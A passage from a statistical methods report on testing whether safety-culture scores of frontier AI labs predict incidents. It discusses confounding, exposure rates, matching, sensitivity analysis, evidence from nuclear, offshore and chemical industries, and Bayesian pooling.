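| 6 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 7 | 0 | none |

With seven controls, the regression estimates nine coefficients from nine labs. It fits every lab perfectly whatever the data are, leaving no residual error for testing any of the estimates. A careful researcher might well want that many controls, to account for users, computing power, staff, revenue, home country, release policy and model capability.

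The fit becomes meaningless long before that point. If culture and three controls were all random numbers, they would still explain, on average, half of the variation in incidents across nine labs. With nine labs, an analysis can reasonably include only about one control, chosen in advance.

### Safety staff may be how culture works

A mediator is something through which culture has its effect. If leaders who care about safety hire more safety staff, and those staff prevent accidents, then safety staffing is a mediator, and controlling for it removes the effect under study.

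Suppose culture affects incidents only by increasing safety staffing. If culture has a correlation of 0.60 with staffing, and staffing has a correlation of −0.50 with incidents, then culture has a correlation of −0.30 with incidents. Adjusting for staffing reduces this to zero, because the numerator of the partial correlation is −0.30 − (0.60 × −0.50) = 0. Culture then appears irrelevant even though it reduces incidents through staffing.

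The same three correlations would arise if staffing were a confounder, for example because a large safety team both prevents accidents and makes colleagues rate the culture highly. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) expresses the bias from omitting a variable in the same terms whether the variable is a confounder or a mediator. Researchers have to decide which one staffing is from knowledge of how labs work, and the order of events helps. Last year's budget can't be a result of this year's culture, so it is a safer control than the current number of safety staff.

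It is harder to decide whether to control for a lab's total resources. A reputation for safety may attract business customers and good researchers, so some of a careful lab's money could be a result of its culture. Controlling for total resources would then understate the effect of culture.

Researchers sometimes try to measure the mediated part separately. In the standard approach, named after Baron and Kenny, they estimate the effect of culture on staffing, then the effect of staffing on incidents with culture held constant, and multiply the two. But money may affect both staffing and incidents, which would distort the second estimate. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives a way to calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

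The data needed to separate culture from lab size and resources aren't available for AI labs. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Of the five that answered the survey, only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described their teams but gave no headcounts.

### Comparing only labs that reached the frontier

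Selecting labs because they reached the frontier can create a link between culture and money that doesn't exist among AI companies in general. Imagine nine companies, one for each combination of low, medium and high caution with low, medium and high funding. Across all nine, caution and funding are unrelated. Suppose that cutting corners can make up for a lack of money, so the six companies that reach the frontier are those whose funding level is at least as high as their caution level. Among those six, caution and funding have a correlation of +0.50.

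If labs reach the frontier this way, richer labs would have better cultures on average, much as in the Index. Good culture might instead help a lab reach the frontier, for example by attracting researchers, and selection would then push the correlation between wealth and culture in the negative direction. Nobody has scored the companies that fell short, so we cannot check either explanation.

Selection can also depend on the outcome. A lab that had a catastrophic accident might close or lose its place at the frontier, and a researcher who listed the frontier labs two years later would leave out the most informative case. Researchers therefore have to fix the list when they measure culture and follow every lab on it until the study ends.

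### Dividing incidents by exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, such as users, deployments or hours of agent work. Dividing incidents by exposure is the most direct way to deal with size, and it costs no degrees of freedom. Here is a hypothetical pair of labs:

| | Consumer lab | Coding lab |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 12 |
| Users | 600 million | 60 million |
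| Hours of agent work | 50 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per 100 million users | 5 | 20 |
| Incidents per 100 million agent hours | 60 | 12 |

The coding lab has fewer incidents than the consumer lab, but four times as many per user. Per hour of agent work, the consumer lab's rate is five times the coding lab's.

The right denominator depends on the kind of incident. The number of users suits harmful chatbot conversations, and the number of agent hours suits unauthorised actions by agents. Neither suits the theft of model weights, since a lab with ten times as many users doesn't have ten times as many copies of its weights to steal. Computing power mixes several kinds of exposure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and serving its products, which carry quite different risks. Companies that publish their weights can't see much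 of their exposure, because anyone can run the model without telling them.

Dividing incidents by exposure assumes that the two rise in proportion. Incidents might instead rise with the square root of exposure, perhaps because a lab fixes each problem once for all its users. A lab with 16 times the exposure of another would then have four times the incidents and a quarter of the incident rate, even if their cultures were identical. A regression can estimate how incidents grow with exposure, but this uses up a degree of freedom.

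In the table of five real labs, dividing incidents by computing power lowers the correlation between Index score and incidents from +0.59 to +0.38, whereas the partial correlation is -0.06, though both methods are meant to remove the effect of size. With so few incidents, one more or one fewer can also change how the labs rank by rate. xAI, with one incident, has almost the same rate as Anthropic, which had two.

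Incident rates also hide the benefit of restraint. If a lab postpones a release because its staff are worried, its exposure and incidents both fall, so the rate may not change. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a lab is likely to do needs the expected number of incidents as well as the rate.

### Matching labs of similar size

Matching compares labs that have similar resources but different culture scores. It requires no assumption about how incidents grow with size, but nine labs form at most four pairs.

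Based on estimated computing power, the obvious pairs are OpenAI with Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Meta, while xAI has no match. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar scores, 2.28 and 2.01, so comparing them would reveal little about culture. Anthropic and Meta are a better pair because their scores differ more, 2.66 and 1.32, and their intervals for computing power overlap. But matching on computing power doesn't account for the fact that Meta's AI lab belongs to a social media company with billions of users, and the harms to children that the Index's reviewers held against Meta have no close equivalent at Anthropic.

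The simplest test for matched data counts the pairs in which the better-scored lab had fewer incidents. Even if that were true of all four pairs, the two-sided p-value would be 2/16, or 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six pairs, or twelve labs.

### Following each lab over time

As with the North Sea installations, comparing changes removes whatever is constant about an organisation. For a lab, that includes its home country, its ownership and probably its policy on publishing weights. The study tests whether incidents fell more, or rose less, at labs whose culture scores rose more than others'. This is the best available answer to Mistral's objection and to the worry about China's regulatory environment.

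Two surveys of nine labs still give only nine changes, so the threshold for significance stays at 0.67. The method also discards whatever is stable about culture. If scores at the same lab have a correlation of 0.8 between years, only about a fifth of the variation between labs' scores is left to work with, and much of what remains may be noise. For two surveys of equal reliability:

reliability of the change = (reliability of the score − correlation between years) / (1 − correlation between years)

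If a score has a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80 between years, the change in that score has a reliability of only 0.50. Surveying about 1,000 people at each lab would raise the reliability of the score to roughly 0.98 and the reliability of the change to 0.90. Large staff surveys therefore improve a study of changes much more than a one-off comparison.

The main problem is that labs' growth is unstable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier. If the company had cut its incidents per dollar of revenue by 80% over that year, it would still have had 2.8 times as many incidents.

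Subtracting the average change across labs in each year removes the growth they share, but labs grow at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic's spending would be 16 times as high after two years and OpenAI's 9 times.

Growth may also affect culture, which would make it a confounder. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been at the company for about nine months. If that is right, most of the people who could answer a survey there today could not have answered one a year ago. A rise in the score might mean that practices had improved, or that new recruits had not yet seen problems. Controlling for growth in staff or revenue is sensible, but nine labs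 provide enough data for only one control variable, so no others could be included.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

None of these methods deals with a confounder that nobody has measured. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The method that Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed needs only the ordinary output of a regression. It describes a confounder by two shares: how much of the variation in culture scores it explains, and how much of the variation in incidents it explains once culture is accounted for. For a culture score with a correlation of r and no other controls, a confounder can reduce the estimated effect to zero if:

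share of incidents × share of culture / (1 − share of culture) ≥ r² / (1 − r²)

The robustness value is the answer when both shares are equal. With f² for the right-hand side:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For a correlation of -0.50, f² is 0.33 and the robustness value is 43%. A confounder that explained 43% of the variation in culture scores and 43% of the variation in incidents that culture scores leave unexplained would be just strong enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If a confounder explained all of that unexplained variation in incidents, it would need to explain only 25% of the variation in culture scores.

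Computing power, a known confounder, shares about 58% of its variation with the Index score across the five labs with estimates. A confounder that closely tied to culture would need to explain only about 24% of the remaining variation in incidents, rather than 43%, and lab size could easily do that.

A confounder too weak to reduce a correlation to zero can still make it non-significant. If a study of nine labs found a correlation of -0.80, a confounder would have to explain 71% of the variance in both variables to reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explained about 28% of the variance in both could make the result non-significant. A correlation of -0.50 across nine labs would not be significant even without a confounder.

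*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts these calculations to treatments that apply to whole groups, as a lab's culture does. The calculations then use shares of the variation between groups, so surveying thousands of employees doesn't make the result more robust to a confounder such as lab size.

For yes-or-no outcomes there is a similar measure, the E-value. If low-scoring labs have RR times the risk of high-scoring labs:

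E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If low-scoring labs have twice the risk of an incident, the E-value is 3.4. To explain away that difference, a confounder would have to be 3.4 times as common among low-scoring labs as among high-scoring ones, and would also have to multiply the risk by 3.4. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker. Four of the five lowest-scored companies in the Index are based outside the United States, while the four highest-scored are all American or American-owned. The link between location and score is about as strong as it could be, so location would only have to double the risk of an incident, or the chance that one becomes public, to explain the difference.

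Sensitivity analysis leaves readers to judge whether a confounder of the required strength is plausible. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists as open problems both how to use expert knowledge in such judgements and how to handle other kinds of bias at the same time as confounding. A robustness value of 43% does not account for bias from incidents that a lab never recorded or from comparing only labs that reached the frontier.

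## Collecting the evidence from other industries

Data from nine labs cannot show how strongly safety culture predicts incidents, even with careful adjustment for lab size. Far more data on the same question exist for nuclear plants, oil installations and chemical works. Results from those industries could give a study of AI labs a reasonable starting value, but only some of the published numbers measure how well safety culture predicts incidents.

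### Eleven outcomes at 63 nuclear sites

The American nuclear survey is the most useful single study because it compares whole organisations and most of its outcomes concern how a hazardous plant is run rather than injuries to staff. Workers answered the questionnaire between 14 June and 11 August 2010, so that year's outcomes include events from before the survey, and only the 2011 figures test whether scores predict later outcomes. The table gives the correlations that Morrow and colleagues found between the sites' overall scores and all eleven outcomes, with asterisks marking statistical significance.

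| Outcome | How the study measured it | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Per 7,000 hours of reactor operation | -0.37* | -0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | Count | -0.21 | -0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to culture, total | Count | -0.39* | -0.20 |
| Findings linked to human performance | Count | -0.28* | -0.12 |
| Findings linked to spotting and fixing problems | Count | -0.37* | -0.27* |
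| Recurring problems still open at year's end | Count | -0.23 | -0.26* |
| Regulator's level of oversight | Scale from 1 to 5 | -0.23 | -0.30* |
| Impurities in plant systems | Index | -0.27* | -0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | Monthly rate | -0.36* | -0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | Percentage | -0.11 | -0.31* |
| Staff accidents | Per 200,000 hours worked | 0.01 | -0.25 |

Six correlations are significant for 2010 and seven for 2011, but only those with scrams, impurities and the findings about fixing problems are significant in both years. The significant correlations run from -0.26 to -0.45. Reporting only that range would be another case of the significance filter, because it leaves out the nine comparisons that were not significant. The average correlation across all eleven outcomes is -0.26 for 2010 and -0.27 for 2011, compared with -0.34 and -0.32 for the significant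 ones alone.

The eleven outcomes are not independent tests. The total number of findings includes the two narrower counts, and the regulator's oversight level depends partly on inspection findings and scrams. Inspectors also decide whether a finding reflects a wider weakness of the kind the regulator associates with safety culture, and an inspector who already thinks a site is complacent may be quicker to decide that it does. Some of these correlations may therefore show that staff and inspectors agree about a site's culture, which is useful but is not the same as predicting failures.

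Five of the outcomes are raw counts, not adjusted for site size. A site with several reactors gives inspectors more to examine and has more people who might complain. If staff at large sites also think less of their managers, size alone could produce a negative correlation. The 2011 figures give little sign of this. The four outcomes that don't depend on size (scrams, impurities, lost power and staff accidents) have an average correlation of -0.32 with the 2010 scores, compared with -0.24 for the five counts. For 2010, the averages are about -0.19 for those four outcomes and -0.30 for the counts, so size may have inflated some of the same-year results.

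Morrow and colleagues also ran regressions that used all nine sub-scores at once. They report that the sub-scores accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 outcomes. But nine columns of random numbers would explain 9/62, or about 15%, of the variation across 63 sites. The adjusted R² allows for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of sites and k is the number of sub-scores. For scrams in 2011, R² is 0.20 and adjusted R² is 1 − 0.80 × 62/53 = 0.06. Five of the eleven outcomes for 2011 have an adjusted R² of zero or slightly less, so the sub-scores did no better than random numbers would. Complaints to the regulator stand out, with an adjusted R² of 0.39.

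Even that regression has odd coefficients. With the other sub-scores held constant, sites that rated their training more highly had more complaints in 2011, as did sites where staff thought safety took priority. Most of the sub-scores correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.9, so a regression on 63 sites can't reliably separate their effects. It is therefore safer to borrow the overall score than any ranking of the sub-scores.

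Morrow and colleagues report that staff accidents were the only outcome with no significant relation to the overall score in either year, and suggest, on thin evidence, that accident rates are less relevant to safety culture. The null result rests mainly on the 2010 correlation of 0.01. The 2011 correlation of -0.25 only just misses significance and is close to the average for all eleven outcomes. Two sub-scores, for questioning attitude and decision-making, did significantly predict the 2011 accidents.

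Anyone reusing the data should also check the summary statistics for scrams in 2011, which are probably a copying error. The paper gives the same average, standard deviation and range for scrams as for recurring problems in that year. It lists a standard deviation of 0.67 for both, but the scram regression implies about 0.98.

### Gas leaks on Norwegian installations

Gas leaks are closer to a catastrophe than most of the outcomes in the nuclear studies. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* found that installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after it. The climate score explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did, which could mean either that climate matters a lot or that the technical indicators were poor.

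All 28 installations belonged to one company, so they probably recorded leaks in the same way. An ordinary correlation across 28 installations must be at least 0.37 in size to be significant. If the true correlation were -0.30, only about a third of such studies would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average about -0.48. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

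Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, used leak records, barrier data and staff surveys covering Norway's whole offshore industry. Using linear regression, they found significant correlations between the number of leaks and climate indicators.

Several earlier attempts to find such relations had been inconclusive. The new analysis was the most extensive so far, so it may have succeeded because it had more data. But researchers who keep analysing related data will also eventually find something significant by chance. The two leak studies probably overlap as well, since a dataset for the whole Norwegian industry would normally include the 28 installations. They are better treated as one piece of evidence.

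### Fires and spills at 62 chemical sites

Payne and colleagues' study of a multinational manufacturer had a similar design, comparing a 2007 survey with incident records from the year before and the year after. The 12 survey questions correlated no better with fires and property damage than with environmental incidents. Across all three kinds of incident, 15 of 288 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about 14.

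The evidence that survey answers predict later incidents is weaker still. Of the 144 correlations between the two, five are significant, and about seven would be expected by chance. Payne and colleagues nevertheless conclude that climate predicts incidents about as well as it reflects past ones. That is fair if it means the two sets of correlations are similar in size, but most of those correlations are close to zero.

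The relation with routine housekeeping may still be real. All 15 significant correlations are negative, and 14 of them involve either the housekeeping question or one about whether health and safety problems are promptly corrected. Good housekeeping had a correlation of -0.44 with minor fires in the following year. Staff can see housekeeping for themselves, and a dirty site may be a direct fire hazard. The question may predict fires because it describes the state of the plant, not because it measures shared beliefs about safety.

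A question that an AI survey would probably want to copy asked whether operators could take corrective action at once, including shutting equipment down, if safety devices failed. It did much worse, with correlations with later incidents ranging from -0.06 to 0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that such questions failed because workers at most sites felt able to act, so answers differed too little between sites. But site averages varied more for this question than for housekeeping, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4, so a lack of variation can't be the explanation.

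The incident figures appear to be raw counts, which brings back the problem of site size. The study also could not analyse the worst accidents, because the company's highest category, which included property damage above $150,000, had too few cases.

### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones. The averages below are "corrected" correlations, which are estimates of what the correlations would have been with perfectly reliable questionnaires. They are suitable for judging how closely climate itself relates to accidents, but a real survey would find somewhat weaker correlations.

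Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, report a corrected correlation of -0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation for individual workers' own perceptions is only -0.14. The organisation-level figure seems the right one for comparing labs, but it comes from six studies covering 190 organisations in total, and there are three reasons to think it overstates how well safety climate predicts accidents and injuries.

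- Most of the studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, so the average mixes the effect of climate on accidents with the effect of accidents on climate.
- Small studies are more likely to be published if they find something. The six studies average 32 organisations each, and at that size a correlation must reach 0.35 to be significant. The uncorrected average is -0.34.
- Companies that let researchers in may differ from those that don't.

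The same data give little support to the worry that correlations are inflated when workers report both the safety climate and their own accidents. If they were, studies using self-reported accidents should find stronger correlations than those using medical and official records. Christian and colleagues found the opposite among groups, with correlations of -0.42 for records and -0.21 for self-reports, though only two studies used self-reports.

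The figure from Beus and colleagues is a better guide to prediction because they separated studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. Their corrected average for later injuries is -0.24, based on 11 studies and 448 groups. They count the climate of work groups and single worksites as "organisational", so some of these studies compared teams within a company, and a relation found between teams may not hold between companies.

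The nuclear survey agrees well with these averages. Its average correlation of -0.27 for 2011 becomes -0.32 after correcting for the site scores' reliability of 0.73.

Beus and colleagues also estimate how much the true correlation varies across settings. Their 95% confidence interval for the average, before correction, runs from -0.37 to -0.07. The credibility interval, which covers the range of true correlations across settings, runs from -0.65 to 0.18. The second interval is the relevant one for frontier AI, which would be a new setting. If true correlations are normally distributed with this spread, about one setting in eight would have no protective relation, or a relation in the wrong direction.

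Some parts of climate predicted injuries more consistently than others. Perceived management commitment to safety had a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only part whose credibility interval excluded zero (-0.41 to -0.18). Scores for safety procedures and safety communication both had correlations of +0.19, based on only four studies and 96 groups. The relation may also be weaker for serious harm. The average correlation was -0.08 in the two studies that counted only injuries serious enough that American employers must record them, compared with -0.24 in studies that also counted minor ones. Two studies with 50 groups are too few to settle this, but a weaker relation for serious harm is the possibility that would matter most for AI.

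### Accidents that change the climate score

Accidents can lower people's opinion of management, so Beus and colleagues argue that a study counting past injuries tests whether injuries predict climate, even if it was designed to test the reverse. They found a corrected correlation of -0.29 between past injuries and climate, slightly stronger than the -0.24 between climate and later injuries. Their explanation is that an injury affects people's perceptions directly, whereas climate can affect injuries only by first changing how people behave.

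They describe the difference as very small, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. More importantly, the backward relation is at least as strong as the forward one. Where injury rates persist from year to year, the backward relation can account for much of an apparent forward relation.

Suppose, hypothetically, that climate has no effect on injuries and merely reflects those of the past year. Suppose also that injury rates in successive years have a correlation of 0.8. Climate would then have a correlation with next year's injuries of:

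−0.29 × 0.8 = −0.23

That is almost exactly the -0.24 that Beus and colleagues found. After controlling for past injuries, the partial correlation would be about -0.01. If injury rates in successive years correlated at only 0.5, the partial correlation would be -0.11, and some predictive value would remain. To tell these cases apart, a study needs to measure the outcome in the years before and after the survey and control for the earlier year. Payne and colleagues had both years but correlated each one with climate separately.

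Running a regression in each direction does not show which variable affects the other. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), an Idaho National Laboratory study for the American nuclear regulator, treats human performance and complaints about safety as affecting each other, and uses each to predict the other. But when a regression has one predictor and both variables come from the same period, reversing it gives the same R² and p-value.

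A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke seems to contradict Beus and colleagues. Beus and colleagues report that its correlation was stronger when studies counted accidents after the survey (-0.33) than when they counted them before (-0.22). Morrow and colleagues give the size of the first correlation as 0.35, based on six studies, and say the second was based on 25.

The likely reason for the disagreement is that Clarke combined studies of individual workers with studies of groups. Nearly all the individual-level studies that Beus and colleagues found looked backwards, and those had a weak average of -0.16. Averaging their 32 individual-level and 10 group-level studies of past injuries gives:

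(32 × −0.16 + 10 × −0.29) / 42 = −0.19

When individual and group studies are pooled, the correlation with earlier injuries is weaker than the -0.24 for later injuries, which is the order Clarke found. The correlation with later injuries looks stronger only because the studies of earlier injuries include so many individual workers. Beus and colleagues raise the mixing of levels as a problem but don't test whether it explains the whole gap. Either way, an estimate for labs should not treat Clarke's figure for later accidents as purely organisational.

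### Questions that measure danger instead of climate

Some climate questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is. Firefighters in even the best-run fire service would say their work is risky, and they also get hurt more often than office workers. Beus and colleagues call such questions contamination, because they measure something other than employees' perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices.

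Questionnaires with more contamination had stronger correlations with past injuries, although the researchers had expected contamination to add noise and so weaken the correlations. Job risk was the most common contaminant. By itself, it correlated at -0.47 with past injuries at the group level, but that figure comes from only three very small studies.

A hypothetical questionnaire shows how large the effect could be. Half its questions concern job risk and have that correlation of -0.47 with injuries, while the rest concern climate and have no relation to injuries. If the two halves are unrelated and equally spread out, the total score has a correlation of -0.47 / √2 = -0.33 with injuries. That is stronger than the average for real climate scores, even though none of it is due to climate.

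Contamination may also explain why climate seemed more strongly related to past injuries than to later ones. In the group-level studies of past injuries, an average of 28% of the questions were contaminated, compared with 4% in the studies of later injuries. The estimate of -0.24 for later injuries is therefore less affected by contamination, as well as more relevant.

A survey of AI labs could easily make the same mistake. Asking staff whether their work involves dangerous capabilities would pick out the labs with the most powerful models, and those labs might have more incidents whatever their culture. Questions about respondents' own sense of responsibility hardly distinguish one site from another, because almost everyone agrees that raising safety concerns is their responsibility. In the nuclear survey, the sub-score for personal responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7, and its average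 correlation with the 2011 outcomes was only -0.12.

### Newer meta-analyses

*Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) appears to be the newest meta-analysis of safety climate and accidents. It combines 120 samples totaling 81,213 people, but its literature search ended in April 2016. A more recent review, *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings*, covers the questionnaires but not how well they predict accidents. The estimates available to a study of AI labs are therefore at least about a decade old.

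Jiang and colleagues compared general questionnaires, which use statements such as "Safety is given a high priority by management", with industry-specific ones. The industry-specific ones better predicted how safely people behave and how risky they think their work is. The general ones better predicted adverse events other than accidents and injuries. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, they did not predict accidents and injuries any better.

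A general safety culture questionnaire would probably predict accidents at AI labs almost as well as one written for them, and its results would be easier to compare with those from other industries. The labs might add a few questions on topics such as evaluations or access to model weights to learn what to fix, and report those answers separately from the general score.

### What each source can lend to an AI estimate

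Most of the meta-analytic evidence is about injuries to workers. Among individual workers, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between perceived safety climate and safe behaviour, and −0.31 between safe behaviour and accidents. If climate worked only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents would be 0.49 × −0.31 ≈ −0.15, and the observed figure is −0.14. This fits the idea that workers in a good climate take more care and so avoid injury.

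At an AI lab, someone who rushes an evaluation is unlikely to be the person harmed, and the harm may come months later through a user the lab has never heard of. The link between careless work and harm could be weaker than in a factory, or stronger, since one careless decision at a lab can affect millions of people. Nobody has measured it. The nuclear and gas-leak studies are closer to the AI case because their outcomes are failures of a hazardous system, but the staff in those studies still work beside the hazard.

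The meta-analyses searched much of the same literature, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent studies would. A fair collection must also keep the less encouraging results, including those from the 13 offshore installations and the naval squadrons. In the table, "after" means the researchers counted the outcome after the survey.

| Source | Units | Outcome and timing | Correlation with climate | What it could lend to an AI estimate |
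|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrow and colleagues | 63 nuclear sites | 11 plant outcomes, same year and after | Average of -0.26, then -0.27 | A size for whole organisations, and how much it varies between outcomes |
| *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* | 28 offshore installations | Gas leaks, before and after | Significant, so probably at least 0.37 in size | Support for using precursors; the size is probably too large |
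| Vinnem and colleagues | Norwegian offshore installations | Gas leaks | Significant | Direction only, and not independent of the row above |
| Payne and colleagues | 62 chemical and manufacturing sites | Spills, fires and damage, before and after | -0.44 to 0.17 for single questions, after | A warning that many plausible questions predict nothing |
| Clarke (2006) | 6 studies of later accidents | Accidents, after | -0.33 or -0.35 | Little, because it mixes individuals with groups |
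| Christian and colleagues | 190 organisations in 6 studies | Accidents and injuries, mostly at the same time | -0.39 | An optimistic upper value for the average |
| Beus and colleagues | 448 groups in 11 studies | Injuries, after | -0.24, with a range across settings of -0.65 to 0.18 | The best available average, and the spread to expect in a new industry |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 samples of workers | Behaviour, perceived risk, accidents and other events | Depends on the type of questionnaire | A reason to use general questions that other industries also use |

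## Combining the evidence in a Bayesian model

Data from other industries give a rough estimate of how strongly safety climate is related to later accidents, but data from nine AI labs alone give almost no information about this. A Bayesian model can combine the two. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about a quantity before the new data arrive, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which expresses beliefs afterwards. Here the quantity is the true correlation between culture and incidents at frontier AI labs, meaning the correlation that would appear with an unlimited number of comparable labs.

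Choosing the width of the prior is harder than doing the calculation, because with so few labs that choice largely determines the result.

### AI as one more industry

The model gives each industry its own true correlation. It works on the Fisher z scale, where an estimate from n organisations scatters around the truth with a variance of 1/(n − 3). Normal(a, b) stands for a bell curve with mean a and variance b. For industry i:

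observed zi ~ Normal(θi, 1/(ni − 3))

Here θi is the industry's true correlation on the z scale. These true correlations vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ:

θi ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

AI follows the same rule, and the nine labs supply one more noisy observation:

θAI ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

observed zAI ~ Normal(θAI, 1/6)

The heterogeneity τ is the spread of the true correlations across industries. If τ were zero, every industry would have the same true correlation, and a nuclear plant would be as informative about AI as an AI lab. If τ were enormous, the other industries would provide almost no information about AI. Values in between produce partial pooling, in which the model pulls each industry's estimate towards the common mean, and pulls harder when the industry has few organisations.

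Giving AI the same distribution as the other industries assumes exchangeability. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) describes this as a judgement that the effects may differ but that nobody can say in advance which will be larger. It does not require the industries to be a random sample. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives a test, which is that seeing the values without their labels should not help anyone guess the labels.

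Anyone who thinks AI is more likely than nuclear power, offshore oil, chemicals or naval aviation to have the weakest true correlation does not regard AI as exchangeable with those fields. One reason to think so is that AI accidents mostly hurt people outside the company.

The model can account for a known difference between studies by including it as a predictor and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. Beus and colleagues found that the length of the period over which studies counted later injuries explained 39% of the variation in the studies' results, so a study of AI labs that counts incidents for three months should borrow mainly from studies with short periods. A predictor for harm to outsiders would be more valuable, but there is little data from which to estimate its effect.

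### The average industry and the next one

Meta-analyses usually report an interval for the mean μ, but someone studying AI labs needs an interval for θAI, which is wider. Each added industry makes the mean more certain, but the next industry will still differ from the mean by an amount of order τ.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate the gap between an average effect and the effect in a new study with 14 studies comparing how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.55, but the interval for the true difference in a new study ran from -0.12 to 0.84. They also built an artificial set of 80 highly inconsistent studies that gave exactly the same mean and interval as eight real trials that agreed with one another. A reader who saw only the mean and its interval could not tell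 that the eight trials were a better guide to the next case.

Their formula for the wider interval is:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. For the 11 studies of later injuries that Beus and colleagues combined, τ is 0.21 and SE is about 0.08, both on the ordinary correlation scale. With t = 2.26, the interval runs from about -0.75 to 0.27. Their credibility interval, -0.65 to 0.18, is narrower because they calculated it as if the mean and spread were known exactly.

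### Estimating the spread from a few industries

With only a few industries, the data hardly constrain τ. For example, three hypothetical industries might have correlations of -0.27 across 63 organisations, -0.45 across 28 and -0.05 across 62. The first matches the nuclear survey's average for 2011, and the other two sample sizes match the gas-leak and chemical studies. The standard estimate of τ on the z scale is 0.14, but its 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.4. If τ were zero, all industries would have the same true correlation, and if it were 1.4, nearly a third would have one stronger than 0.9 in either direction, which is implausible.

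The formula for a new industry then gives an interval too wide to be useful. With three studies, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from -0.99 to 0.97. Even that interval may be unreliable, because the method relies heavily on a large-sample approximation, as Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018) note in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*.

A Bayesian analysis avoids this by giving τ its own prior, which strongly affects the answer when there are few groups. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows this with the results of test-coaching programmes at eight schools. The test was scored from 200 to 800, so the spread between schools could hardly exceed 100 points. A flat prior on the spread worked well and supported values up to about 20. The inverse-gamma, a popular prior that was meant to be neutral, forced the spread towards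 zero.

When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the flat prior also failed, leaving a long tail of impossibly large spreads. He recommends the flat prior in general, but a half-Cauchy prior when there are fewer than about five groups. The half-Cauchy is one side of a bell-like curve with a heavy tail, wide enough to cover all plausible values while making absurd ones unlikely. In later simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less bias than inverse-gamma priors in most settings.

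In the example with three hypothetical industries, suppose the observed correlation across nine AI labs is -0.60. Two analysts both use a half-normal prior for τ (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero). The first sets its scale to 0.1, believing that industries are much alike, and the second sets it to 0.5. After averaging over τ, the first analyst estimates a correlation for AI of about -0.27, with an interval from -0.53 to -0.03. The second estimates -0.36, with an interval from -0.75 to 0.03. Only the first interval excludes zero, although both analysts have the same data.

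Neither analyst has made a mistake, so analysts should justify their prior for τ in writing before the lab data come in. Readers should also see the posterior for τ, not just its effect on the answer. The software package *bayprior* (2026) exports this posterior so that reviewers can see how much heterogeneity was assumed in the borrowing.

### A posterior for nine labs

The calculation is simplest once the evidence from other industries has been boiled down to a single bell curve for θAI. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the labs' result, in which each counts in proportion to its precision, or one divided by its variance:

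posterior mean = (prior mean / prior variance + 6 × observed z) / (1 / prior variance + 6)

posterior variance = 1 / (1 / prior variance + 6)

The 6 is n − 3 for nine labs, so they contribute six units of information.

Suppose again that the labs show a correlation of -0.60, which is -0.69 on the z scale. Let the prior have its centre at r = -0.25, or -0.26 on the z scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its precision is 1/0.15², or 44.4:

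posterior mean = (−0.255 × 44.4 − 0.693 × 6) / (44.4 + 6) = −15.5 / 50.4 = −0.31

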